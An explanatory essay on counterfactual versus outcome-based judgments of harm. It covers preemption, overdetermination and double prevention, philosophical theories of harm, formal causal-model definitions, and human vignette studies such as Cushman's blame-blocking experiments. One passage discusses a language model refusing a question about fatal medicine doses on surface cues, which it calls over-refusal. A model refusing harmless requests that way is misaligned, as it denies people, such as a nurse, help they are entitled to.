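# Do language models judge harm counterfactually or by outcome?

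## Harm, cause and outcome in three kinds of case

Judging harm counterfactually means comparing what happened to a victim with what would have happened if the person being judged had acted differently. Judging harm by outcome means looking only at what the person did and how the victim ended up. The two methods agree in most everyday cases, such as when a driver runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg, which would not have been broken if the driver had stopped. They disagree when the injury would have happened anyway.

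Philosophers and lawyers have argued over such cases for decades. Psychologists present them to people as vignettes, short stories in which the experimenter varies one or a few details. The same kind of story can test language models. Users ask these models who was to blame for something, and companies train them to refuse requests that could lead to harm. It is unclear whether a model's answers depend on the causal structure of a case, its bad outcome, or just the alarming words in it.

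### Two rules and a third notion

The most familiar counterfactual method is the but-for test in law, under which an act made a difference if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort (the law of civil wrongs). The procedure is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", as Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court wrote in the Bostock discrimination case (quoted in National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*).

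The outcome rule is cruder because it depends only on what the agent did and what happened to the victim, not on what would have happened otherwise or how the outcome came about. Someone following it would conclude that a poisoner harmed a victim who died, without checking whether the poison caused the death or whether the victim would have died anyway.

An actual cause is an event that brought about an outcome on a particular occasion, whether or not a backup cause was in place. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, Sufficient Reason*, gives the example "Assassin's poisoning the coffee caused Victim to die", which is a claim about one cup of coffee and one death, not the general truth that poison kills.

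### Four stories

In preemption, one cause produces the outcome and stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. Suppose Anna plans to poison her uncle's coffee, and Ben, who also wants the uncle dead, stands by with a second vial of poison in case she loses her nerve. Anna pours in a fatal dose, so Ben puts his vial away, and the uncle dies. Philosophers call this early preemption because the backup plan ends before the uncle dies. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the philosopher David Lewis's theory of causation with a similar pair of assassins, one of whom holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger.

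In late preemption, only the outcome itself stops the backup cause from taking effect. Suppose Carla puts a fast poison in a man's soup, and Dan, who knows nothing of her, puts a slow one in his wine. The man finishes both, and Carla's poison kills him within ten minutes. Without it, Dan's would have killed him by midnight. In the textbook version, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had stood.

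In overdetermination, two or more causes operate together, and each is enough to produce the outcome. For example, Erik and Fay shoot a man at the same instant, and either bullet alone would have killed him. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) pairs this structure with preemption, in which either of two routes might have been enough to produce the outcome but only one operates.

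In double prevention, one act stops something that would have prevented the outcome. Suppose Greg pushes a man off a pier, and the man cannot swim. A lifeguard would reach him in time, but Hugh holds her back, and the man drowns. Hugh is the double preventer, the agent who removes the safeguard. Hall named the structure in *Two Concepts of Causation*, using a wartime story in which a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have shot down a bomber, and the bombing goes ahead.

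### From the but-for test to actual causes

The but-for test correctly identifies both Greg and Hugh as causes, since the man would have lived if either had stayed at home. It fails in the other stories. The man would still have died that night without Carla's poison, and also without Dan's, so the test counts neither as a cause, although somebody plainly poisoned him. Erik and Fay each fail the test too, because the other's bullet would have killed the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) reports that nearly everyone judges a preempting event such as Carla's poisoning to be a cause, though it names Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens as dissenters.

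Courts do not accept these conclusions of the test either. In Anglo-American law, if one person's fire burns a house down just before a second fire arrives, that person is liable and the person who started the second fire is not. If two culpable people each do enough to cause the harm at the same time, both are liable. In 2014, the US Supreme Court considered a 20-year minimum sentence for dealers whose drugs result in a death. According to SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States*, it required but-for causation "at least" when the drug was not sufficient by itself to kill, which left open whether the same rule applies when the drug was sufficient.

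One repair is to describe the outcome more precisely. Carla's victim would have died by midnight in any case, but not at ten past eight, so his death at that moment does depend on her. Hall replies with a variation on the rock-throwers in which Billy's rock carries a computer. If Suzy's throw goes even slightly astray, Billy's rock will break the bottle at exactly the same moment and in exactly the same way. Suzy's throw no longer affects when or how the bottle breaks, yet it still breaks the bottle. Describing outcomes this precisely also counts too many things as causes. A heavy dinner that slows a poison changes when the victim dies, but Lewis thought it wrong to count the dinner as a cause of death.

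Another repair keeps the counterfactual question and changes what one may hold fixed while asking it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a definition with three conditions:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts (possibly an empty set) such that, if those facts stay as they actually were and the act is absent, the outcome does not happen.
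3. The cause contains no idle parts.

With the set empty, the definition reduces to the but-for test.

A small model of the soup and the wine shows the difference. Let C and D stand for Carla and Dan giving their poisons, and let each variable equal 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not:

- Carla's poison kills: CK = C
- Dan's poison kills: DK = D and not CK
- The man dies: CK or DK

In the actual case, C, D and CK are 1 and DK is 0. If C is set to 0 and the other variables are allowed to change in response, DK becomes 1 and the man dies from Dan's poison, so Carla's act fails the but-for test. If C is set to 0 while DK is held at its actual value of 0, neither poison kills the man and he lives, so Carla's act counts as an actual cause.

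The same move does not work for Dan. The death would depend on him only if Carla's poison had not killed, but it did, and the definition permits only actual values. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) spells out this restriction for the rock-throwers.

The man would still have died if only one of Erik and Fay had fired, but he would have lived if neither had. Under this definition, the pair of shots is the cause of his death, and each shot is part of that cause. Other accounts count each shot as a cause on its own. Legal theorists, for instance, count an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm, and each shot belongs to such a set without the other. Lewis doubted that people have clear judgments about these cases, so his view fits poorly with how courts treat them.

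### What each rule predicts

The table shows whether the agent harmed the victim when each notion is used as a rule about harm and the death counts as the bad outcome.

| Agent | Outcome rule | But-for test | Actual-cause rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who poisons the coffee | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben, her backup, who never acts | No | No | No |
| Carla, whose fast poison kills | Yes | No | Yes |
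| Dan, whose slow poison comes too late | Yes | No | No |
| Erik, who shoots at the same instant as Fay | Yes | No | Yes, as part of a cause |
| Fay, who shoots at the same instant as Erik | Yes | No | Yes, as part of a cause |
| Greg, who pushes the man into the water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugh, who holds back the lifeguard | Yes, if restraining a rescuer counts as acting against the victim | Yes | Yes on the definition above, but disputed |

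The outcome rule and the actual-cause rule agree about Anna, Carla, Erik and Fay. A model's verdict against all four could therefore come from tracing the causes, or only from the fact that somebody attacked a man who then died. The two rules disagree about Dan, because he tried to kill a man with poison and the man died, but Dan did not cause the death.

Another check is to compare matched stories that differ only in whether a backup exists. Removing Ben from Anna's story changes the but-for verdict on her from no to yes and leaves the other two verdicts unchanged. A judge who treats Anna more leniently when Ben is standing by is therefore using information that the outcome rule leaves out. However, an unchanged verdict does not show that the judge ignored the backup, because the judge may have considered it and found it irrelevant to what Anna caused.

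Billy's presence can reasonably be treated as irrelevant. Lewis proposed settling Suzy's case by comparing her throw with an identical throw in a world without Billy, where the shattering does depend on her throw. Hall also finds it strongly intuitive that the causal facts about her throw should be the same in both situations. For Dan, the useful comparison is with a world without Carla. His poison kills in that world, so the but-for and actual-cause verdicts both change from no to yes, and only the outcome rule gives the same answer in both worlds.

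A person can therefore follow the counterfactual structure of a case without obeying the but-for test. Someone who blames Carla for the death and clears Dan departs from the test, which would clear Carla. Yet both verdicts rest on a counterfactual difference, because the death depends on Carla's poison and not on Dan's when the rest of the story is held fixed. An experimenter who scored answers only against the but-for test would mark these verdicts wrong even though they follow the counterfactual structure. Wording can also spoil the comparison, since a model can clear Dan without any causal reasoning if the vignette includes the statement that his poison "had no effect".

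Greg and Hugh pose a different difficulty, because the death depended equally on both men and the three rules barely distinguish them. Hall's answer was that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production, and that only Greg has the second. His push is the productive cause, the event linked to the outcome by a direct physical process, while Hugh never came near the drowning man.

Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, argues instead that removing a preventer causes the harm only if the preventer was already holding the harm back, as when someone shoves away a pillar that is propping up another. A lifeguard still on the sand is not yet holding anything back, so on this view Hugh is not a cause of the drowning. Skow treats a real killing the same way. Judge Tally sent a telegram telling an operator not to deliver a warning to a man named Ross, and the men hunting Ross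 caught and killed him. Courts, however, often hold people in Hugh's position liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives obstructing a lifeguard as a standard example of double prevention that brings liability for the death.

### Four questions that studies run together

Researchers can ask whether the agent caused the death, whether the act harmed the victim, whether the act was blameworthy or impermissible, or whether a model will help with it. They often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, and the stories show why that is risky.

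Dan did not cause the death, but he meant to kill the man and did everything he could to succeed. He is no less blameworthy because Carla was faster. A model that calls him wicked makes a causal mistake only if it also says that his poison killed the man.

Anna caused her uncle's death, but whether she harmed him depends on the account of harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. Anna's act did not harm her uncle on this account, because Ben's vial meant he would have been no better off if she had not acted. On rival accounts, her act did harm him.

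Causing harm also does not establish blame. A boulder that rolls onto a hiker harms the hiker but is not to blame, and a person who uses justified force in self-defence harms the attacker. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, warns that people tend to call an act harmful more readily when they think it wrong. Beckers and colleagues separate harm from justification in the case of a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its passenger, to avoid a worse crash. The manufacturer can grant that the car harmed the passenger and still argue that it was right to steer that way. If a model is asked only whether Dan "harmed" the man, a yes could be a judgement about the death or about Dan's character.

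In helping cases, unlike the other two kinds, the question arises before there is any outcome to trace. Suppose someone asks a model how much of a common medicine would be fatal. The model cannot tell whether anyone will die. If the figure is in every pharmacology textbook, the model is in roughly the same position as Anna with Ben behind her, because the person could find out even if the model refused. The counterfactual impact of an answer, the difference it makes compared with what the person could do without it, would then be small.

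A model might still refuse because the worst possible outcome is a death, or because "fatal" is a surface cue, a word that often accompanies harm but doesn't establish it. A nurse checking that a patient is safe could type the same sentence as a poisoner. Refusing the nurse would be an over-refusal, which means refusing a request that would do no harm if answered.

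## What theories of harm predict when the harm would have happened anyway

The counterfactual comparative account implies that Anna did not harm her uncle, and many philosophers count implications like this against it. Pitcovski (2022) still describes it in *Explaining Harm* as the most common approach to overall harm, and several of its rivals are revisions of it.

### The account and its two problems

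The account compares two courses of events. Take an event e and a person S. Let W(e) stand for how well S's life goes as things actually went. Let W(not-e) stand for how well it goes in the closest possible world without e, which is the world that departs from ours only as far as it must to leave e out. Then:

- e harms S overall if and only if W(not-e) > W(e)
- the size of the harm is W(not-e) − W(e)

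"Overall" means on balance, after weighing the good effects against the bad.

The philosopher Ben Bradley devised two cases in which this comparison seems to go wrong. In the first, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him. In the closest world without the heart attack, the cannonball kills him a moment later. W(not-e) and W(e) are therefore practically equal, so the comparison implies that the heart attack did not harm Batman, even though it killed him.

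In the second case, Batman buys golf clubs for his partner Robin, but their enemy the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. In the closest world where Batman does not change his mind, Robin gets the clubs and is happier, so W(not-e) is higher than W(e). The theory therefore implies that Batman's change of mind harmed Robin. Bradley finds this implausible, because Batman merely failed to benefit Robin.

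The account fails to count a harm in the first case and wrongly counts an event as harmful in the second, so a repair that only makes it easier for an event to count as harmful cannot fix both errors.

### Hanna's defence

Hanna defends the account in both cases. For the heart attack, Hanna distinguishes overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. Invasive surgery that saves a patient's life is harmful in one respect but beneficial overall. Batman's heart attack is harmful in some respects, since it hurts and kills him, but it is not harmful overall unless it hurts more than the cannonball would have. Hanna argues that this explains why the heart attack seems harmful but seems to matter less than one that cuts short what would have been a long life. Bradley partly agrees, granting that if Batman knew he was about to die either way, he probably would not care which of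 the two killed him.

Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin by changing his mind about giving him the golf clubs. The Joker harmed Robin slightly by depriving him of a present, and he did so only by getting Batman to change his mind. If the change of mind did not harm Robin, it is hard to see how the Joker did. Whether the change of mind harmed Robin also depends on how firmly Batman intended to give him the clubs. If Batman was always likely to keep them, Robin may still not get them in the closest world where Batman does not change his mind.

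Hanna revises the account because of a third case. Knight loses his temper and chokes Phil. Knight has been taking anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. On the original account, the choking benefited Phil. For free acts, the revised account compares the act with the closest world in which the agent does not freely do anything of that type. The agent's most basic intention determines the type. Knight's most basic intention was to hurt Phil. If he had not tried to hurt Phil at all, Phil would have been fine, so on the revised account the choking was harmful.

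Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* gives a counterexample to Hanna's rule. Suppose Knight also has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If he had not been trying to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him with the bat, and Phil would have ended up worse off. The rule then implies that the choking did not harm Phil. It has this problem because removing a bad intention does not settle what the agent would have done instead.

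The revision does not change the verdict on Anna either, because if she had not tried to kill her uncle, Ben would have done it. Hanna accepts that when one person's free act preempts another's in this way, the preempting act is harmful in a respect but not overall.

### A baseline of doing nothing

Immerman instead proposes that a person harms someone by leaving them worse off than if the person had done nothing. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have been unhurt, so the choking harmed him whatever else Knight might have done. Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the clubs or giving them to the Joker, because either way Robin is as well off as if Batman had done nothing.

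This baseline handles omission better than the original account does, but it implies that a man who adopts a dog and then neglects it has failed to benefit the dog rather than harmed it. Immerman accepts this implication and replies that failing to benefit can still be very wrong.

Preemption by a second party remains a problem. Immerman extends the account to events by asking what would have happened if the event had done nothing to the victim. If Batman's heart had not failed, the cannonball would have killed him, so the account still implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Immerman also discusses two rival gangsters with orders to kill the same politician. One kills him, knowing that the other would otherwise have done so. The baseline implies that the killing did not harm the politician, which Immerman admits may seem counterintuitive.

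In one reply, Immerman compares the gangster with a rescuer who pushes a pedestrian out of the path of one car and accidentally into the path of another. The pedestrian would have died anyway, and Immerman thinks the rescuer clearly did not harm her. It is hard to see how only one of the two cases could involve harm. But the cases would also match if both the gangster and the rescuer caused harm and only the gangster was to blame. Someone who separates harm from blame, as Hanna does, has no reason to rule that out.

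### Harm by several agents at once

The original account looks worse in cases of overdetermination, because it can imply that nobody harmed the victim. The victim died, but neither Erik's shot nor Fay's, taken individually, made him worse off.

The philosopher Neil Feit answers with the idea of plural harm. In its simplest form, as Pitcovski reports it, a group of events together harms someone if that person would have been better off had none of them occurred, and if no smaller group within it would have made the same difference. The man would have lived if neither Erik nor Fay had fired, so the two shots together harmed him. Hanna uses the same idea to explain how each shot can be harmful in one respect, because it belongs to a group that deprives the man of his future.

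Plural harm does not distinguish a cause from a backup that had no effect. Pitcovski considers two snipers. One kills a man, and the other's bullet hits him after he is dead. On Feit's analysis, neither shot harmed him alone, but the two harmed him together. Hanna likewise includes the cannonball in the group that harms Batman, although it struck a corpse. By the same reasoning, Dan's slow poison belongs with Carla's fast one in the group that deprived their victim of his remaining years. The theory therefore does not distinguish Carla from Dan, though that distinction matters most when asking who killed the man.

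Immerman describes two assassins working as a team. The first gives a witness an irreversible toxin that causes hours of unconsciousness, then hours of agony, then death. The second stabs the witness to death while the witness is still unconscious. The toxin spared the witness from being awake for the stabbing, and the stabbing spared the witness the hours of agony, but together they ended a life that would otherwise have continued. Immerman concludes that the two acts together were harmful, but leaves open whether each act was harmful by itself and how much of the harm to assign to each assassin.

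We can blame someone for an act without first deciding whether it caused harm. Erik can be fully to blame for trying to kill a man even if his shot, taken alone, made the man no worse off.

### Causing, explaining and adversely affecting

Causal accounts instead define harming as causing someone to be in a bad state. This definition applies even if the victim would have ended up in that state anyway, so preemption is less of a problem for these accounts. However, the simplest version has trouble with death. If being dead is not a bad state, because there is nobody left to be in it, then this version implies that killing someone painlessly does not harm them.

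A common repair counts a state as bad if the person would have been better off without it. Batman's heart attack caused him to be dead, and he would have been better off not being dead, so it harmed him. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, object with a story in which Batman is ill and a hundred fans queue up, each with a pill that would cure him. The last fan's pill also tastes of strawberries and would leave him slightly happier. The first fan gives him an ordinary pill, which causes him to be moderately well off. In the nearest scenario where he is not moderately well off, he gets the strawberry pill and is better off still. The repaired account therefore implies that the fan who cured Batman harmed him.

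Pitcovski replaces causation with explanation. On this account, an event harms someone to the extent that the states that obtain because of it are bad for them, or the states that fail to obtain because of it would have been good for them. The first sniper's bullet explains why the victim is dead and the second's does not, so the account distinguishes the killer from the backup. It also avoids counting some harmless events as harmful. Suppose a new wall blocks Noah's view, and a tree blossoms in the wall's shade. The tree would not have blossomed without the wall, and in the closest world without the blossom there may be no wall. The comparative account then implies that the blossom harmed Noah. Pitcovski's account does not, because the blossom explains nothing about his view. But Pitcovski concedes that theories of explanation differ over preemption, and falls back on plural harm for theories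 on which the first bullet does not explain the death.

Johansson and Risberg propose a simpler account, in which harming someone means adversely affecting their well-being. They observe that a stock market crash can adversely affect an economy even if another event would otherwise have damaged it just as badly. By that reasoning, Batman's heart attack harmed him even though the cannonball would otherwise have killed him. They think it is unclear whether Batman harmed Robin by keeping the golf clubs, and they present this as an advantage of their account because it is equally unclear whether keeping the clubs adversely affected Robin's well-being.

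Critics could object that the proposal only restates the question. Johansson and Risberg concede that it is less informative than its rivals, but argue that it still rules them out. The lack of detail is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to score answers, because the proposal gives no procedure for deciding disputed cases. Whoever applies it has to rely on the same judgment that it was supposed to explain.

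### Counterfactual harm as a number

Two research groups have instead defined harm with structural causal models, which are sets of variables and rules like the equations for the soup and the wine.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so they are equally good if judged only by outcomes. But the second drug kills some patients who would have lived without it, which the first never does. These patients are 10% of those treated, because half of the 20% who are allergic would have recovered untreated.

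Their formula generalises this count. The harm of an action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is a default action used as the baseline, and U is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. For each outcome y* that the default action might have produced, the formula multiplies the probability that y* would have occurred, given what actually happened, by how much better off the person would have been. It then sums the results. The "max" replaces negative differences with zero, so outcomes in which the person would have been worse off do not cancel the harm. An integral replaces the sum when outcomes vary continuously.

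Specifying a default action resolves the golf club problem. If the giver has no obligation, the default is to keep the clubs, so keeping them is compared with itself and does no harm. If the giver is a shop clerk and the customer has already paid, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them causes a harm of 1. The formula does not determine which default is right. Richens and colleagues liken this choice to a clinical trial, where the researcher has to choose what to compare a treatment with.

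Preemption requires a second version of the formula, which counts only some of an action's effects. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. Bob's utility is 1 if he has the clubs and 0 otherwise, and Eve steals them only if Alice does not.

| Situation | Alice steals | Eve steals | Bob's utility | Harm by Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | 0 | |
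| Default action, all effects included | No | Yes | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Default action, Eve held as she was | No | No | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The second row shows the total harm, which is zero, as it is on the comparative account. The third row shows what Richens and colleagues call the direct harm, which is calculated by blocking the path from Alice's choice to Eve's.

In two further stories, whether Alice harms Bob depends on whether we measure direct harm or total harm. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice, unable to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The same equations describe both stories. If Bob's outcomes are scored 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, Alice's act has a direct harm of 2 − 1 = 1 and a total harm of 0 in each. Richens and colleagues think Alice harmed Bob by stealing from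 him but not by shooting him, so they use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. Their reason is that Alice shot Bob precisely because of what Eve was about to do. This is a judgment about Alice's purpose, which is not part of the causal model.

The method gives less expected results for the other structures. Fay's shot does not depend on Erik's, so there is no path to block, and Erik's shot has a harm of zero under both versions. Hugh, who held back the lifeguard, caused a total harm of 1, because the man would otherwise have lived. But Hugh affected the man only through the lifeguard. Richens and colleagues suggest leaving out effects that run through other people's actions when judging how harmful an act is in itself. Leaving them out makes Alice's theft harmful but also makes Hugh's act harmless.

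### Actual causes and a default utility

Beckers and colleagues build their definition on actual causes, which they identify by holding some facts fixed while removing the act. They add a utility for each outcome and a default utility d, the level that the person could reasonably expect. An act harms a person if two conditions hold:

- **H1:** The actual outcome has a utility below d.
- **H2:** There is some alternative act such that doing the actual act instead of the alternative caused the actual outcome instead of a better one.

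The harm is strict if a third condition also holds for that alternative:

- **H3:** The alternative would not in fact have led to anything worse.

For Batman's heart attack, let d be the utility of being alive. He died, so H1 holds. The cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack is an actual cause of his being dead instead of alive, and H2 holds. If we remove the heart attack without holding anything fixed, the cannonball kills him, which is no worse than what happened. H3 therefore holds too, and the heart attack strictly harmed him.

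In the self-driving car example, the car prevents a worse crash by steering into a fence. A stationary car blocks the road 8 seconds ahead, but the system allows a human driver 10 seconds to take over, so the car swerves into the fence and injures its passenger, Bob. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. With d set at 1, H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because Bob would be unhurt if we removed the swerve but held fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car. H3 fails because without the swerve the car would in fact have hit the stationary car, and his utility would have been 0. The car therefore harmed Bob, but did not strictly harm him. Bob can dispute this by adding a third option to the model, in which the car alerts him and he steers to safety. Compared with that option, the swerve did strictly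 harm him.

The definition handles omissions through the default utility. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his outcome was not below the default. H1 therefore fails, and Batman did not harm him by not giving him any. A waiter who gets no tip falls below the default in the United States, but not in a country where people seldom tip.

Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues' definition lets the modeller choose which paths to block, which gives too much freedom to obtain the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which using actual causation to define harm finds too much of it. A soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first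 sniper did not fire and suppose that the officer had swum out, the soldier lives. The officer's decision therefore counts as harming the soldier, although the officer could not have saved him. This is a serious objection for cases of inevitable harm, because the analysis holds fixed a fact that would have been false if the officer had acted.

### Scoring a model without a neutral answer key

The table applies the theories to three of the cases.

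| Account | Did the heart attack harm Batman? | Did Erik's shot alone harm the man? | Did keeping the clubs harm Robin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative | No | No | Yes |
| Hanna | In a respect, not overall | In a respect, not overall | Yes, if he would otherwise have got them |
| Immerman | No | Left open; the pair did | No |
| Plural harm | Only together with the cannonball | Only together with Fay's shot | Yes |
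| Johansson and Risberg | Yes | Yes, if a redundant shot can adversely affect him | Unclear |
| Richens and colleagues | Directly, not in total | No | No, unless giving is the default |
| Beckers and colleagues | Yes | No, but the pair did | No, unless he could expect them |

Scoring verdicts about harm only against the comparative account has the same flaw as scoring those about causes only against the but-for test. A language model that says Anna harmed her uncle is wrong on the comparative account but right on Beckers and colleagues' definition, which also uses a counterfactual.

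Narrower questions avoid much of the dispute. Nearly all these theorists would agree that Anna's poison killed her uncle, that he would have died without it, and that he would have lived if neither she nor Ben had wanted him dead. A model that gets one of these wrong has misread the story. Only the judgment that Anna harmed him depends on a theory, and a researcher can still check whether the model makes that judgment consistently across stories. The story also has to make the baseline clear, because two models could give different answers about an unpaid tip simply because the answers are based on different countries' tipping customs.

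The philosophical literature cannot supply the missing answer key, because it argues mostly from its authors' own intuitions. A typical paper describes a case, reports what seems intuitive and rejects any theory that implies otherwise. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, shows how unstable such reports can be, using three stories:

- A fielder catches a baseball that was heading towards astronauts on the moon but would soon have fallen to the ground anyway.
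- A hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon, and the receptionist, who has plenty of others, gives it to a new guest, whose free drink makes him ill.
- A loan shark breaks a man's legs just before hired thugs arrive to do the same.

Northcott reports that people usually deny that the fielder protected the astronauts or that the first guest harmed the second, but agree that the loan shark harmed his victim. All three stories have the same preemption structure, and Northcott attributes the different reactions to framing. If that is correct, a model that reproduced all three reactions would match people's judgments but could not be relying on causal structure alone.

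## Experiments with people on preemption and overdetermination

Vignette experiments replace a philosopher's own intuitions with the answers of several hundred people. Those answers depend heavily on whether the question is about cause, responsibility, blame, punishment or harm.

### The killer with a backup

Philosophers usually assume that people would call Anna or Carla the cause of death. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* describes two mafia bosses who separately decide to have the same police chief shot. Don Corleone's gunman arrives first and kills him. Don Barzini's gunman, a perfect shot, arrives too late to fire. The paper's argument takes as a premise that Corleone's order caused the death and Barzini's was only a backup, but no participants rated the story.

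Most people would probably agree with it, but their agreement would not show that they had reached it by imagining what would have happened without Corleone's order. *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments* (Mandel, 2003) reports three experiments in which participants thought about an event either counterfactually or factually before judging causality, blame, preventability and control. The two kinds of thinking did not differ in their effect on causal judgments.

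Mandel also proposed that causal and counterfactual judgments are independent. Jiménez-Leal disputes this, arguing from further experiments that people need to understand what causes what in a situation before they can imagine alternatives to it. If so, someone's judgment that the chief would have died anyway may depend on already understanding who shot him and who was waiting.

### Attempts overtaken by another cause

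There is better evidence about people in a position like Dan's, who try to harm someone and fail while the same harm comes from elsewhere. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, studied them with stories in eight settings. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions vary three things independently:

- whether Jenny believes that the heat will burn her partner's hand
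- whether she wants it to
- whether it does

Cushman asked different groups of 160 people different questions, which they answered on seven-point scales. In the harmless versions of the first two experiments, the partner let go of the metal in time.

In the third experiment, the partner suffered a burn in every version. Either Jenny's weld caused it, or the partner let go in time and then picked up a different piece of hot metal. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

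| Question | What the third factor varied | Belief | Desire | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | Whether harm occurred | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | Whether harm occurred | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | Whether harm occurred | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | Whether harm occurred | 38% | 30% | 20% |
| How wrong was it? | Whether the agent caused the harm | 64% | 18% | 6% |
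| How much blame? | Whether the agent caused the harm | 25% | 3% | 56% |
| How much punishment? | Whether the agent caused the harm | 36% | 10% | 36% |

People judged wrongness and permissibility mainly by what Jenny believed and wanted. The outcome affected judgments of blame and punishment much more. When every story ended in harm, who or what caused the harm influenced blame more than any other single factor.

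People also blamed and punished a failed attempt less when the victim suffered the same harm from another source than when the victim escaped unhurt. Wrongness ratings fell too, by a small but statistically reliable amount. Cushman still treats them as essentially unchanged, because people used the information about belief, desire and cause in much the same way as before.

A fourth experiment tested the same effect with prison sentences. Brown, a runner, wants to kill his rival Smith and sprinkles poppy seeds on Smith's salad, wrongly believing that Smith is allergic to them. In one version, Smith is unharmed. In the other, the salad already contains hazelnuts, which Smith is allergic to, and he dies. Each participant read one version and chose a sentence for Brown, from none to life.

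| | Smith unharmed: no prison | Smith killed by the hazelnuts: no prison |
|---|---|---|
| First sample (200 people per version) | 19.5% | 34.5% |
| Second sample (100 people per version) | 16% | 45% |

Among participants who gave Brown some prison time, sentence length did not differ reliably between the versions. The effect came from participants who gave him no prison time.

Cushman calls this "blame blocking". When someone has died, people look for the cause of death. They find the hazelnuts rather than Brown, and some never consider what he was trying to do. When nobody has died, there is no cause to look for, so they judge him on his intentions. A second wrongdoer sharing the punishment cannot explain Brown's lighter treatment, because the hazelnuts were an accident.

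The printed version of the hazelnut story mistakenly attributes the nut allergy to Brown at one point. This error might have confused some readers, but it cannot explain the whole effect, because the third experiment found the same leniency across eight different stories.

None of the rules for judging harm predicts this leniency. Brown does the same thing in both versions, and his seeds have no effect in either, so he is not responsible for a death under the but-for test or the actual-cause rule. Someone following the outcome rule would judge him more harshly when Smith dies, but participants were more lenient. An outcome can therefore influence people's judgments even when they are not following the outcome rule.

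Further testing is needed to know whether this finding applies to Dan. Brown's attempt could never have worked, so the hazelnuts did not preempt it. Dan's poison would have killed the man if Carla's had not been faster, and people may be less forgiving of someone who came that close. Cushman's experiments provide even less evidence about Carla, because they did not compare a successful killer who had a backup with one who had none. Participants also did not rate whether Brown caused the death or harmed Smith.

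*Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), a review of research on moral judgment, cites Cushman's work as evidence that people judge wrongness chiefly by the agent's mental state. It adds that people may reason backwards from an outcome to a mental state. For example, someone who learns that a victim died may become more inclined to think that the agent intended the death. If a story leaves the agent's intention vague, participants can therefore infer it from the outcome, which can make the outcome look more important than it is.

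### Two people who do the same thing in turn

*The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the order of events matters in itself. The 2,022 participants, recruited online, read a story in which two people perform the same action at different times. Alice and Zoe work for the same company, and nobody knows that its central computer sends an empty email whenever two people are logged in at once. One logs in after the other, and the computer sends the email.

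Neither Alice's log-in nor Zoe's would have triggered the email alone, so this is not preemption. Both women pass the but-for test in every version of the story, so the test does not distinguish between them. Of the participants, 1,283 answered the question "Who caused" the email to be sent by choosing Alice, Zoe, both, neither or "not sure".

When the two logged in at the same moment, 81.5% of people answered "both". When one logged in half an hour after the other, 39.5% answered "both" and 43.9% named only the later person. Many people apparently pick the action that completes the conditions for the effect. That habit could mislead them in a case of preemption. If Dan gave his poison second, it might look like the final step, even though Carla's had already begun to kill the man.

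Breaking a rule affected participants' judgments more than timing did. In some versions, company policy allowed only Alice to log in during the morning, so that somebody would always be free to answer the phone. The rule had nothing to do with the email fault. Even so, when Zoe broke it and both women logged in at the same time, 80.4% of participants said that Zoe alone had caused the email, and only 12.0% said that both women had. When Zoe broke the rule and logged in before Alice, 62.7% still named only Zoe.

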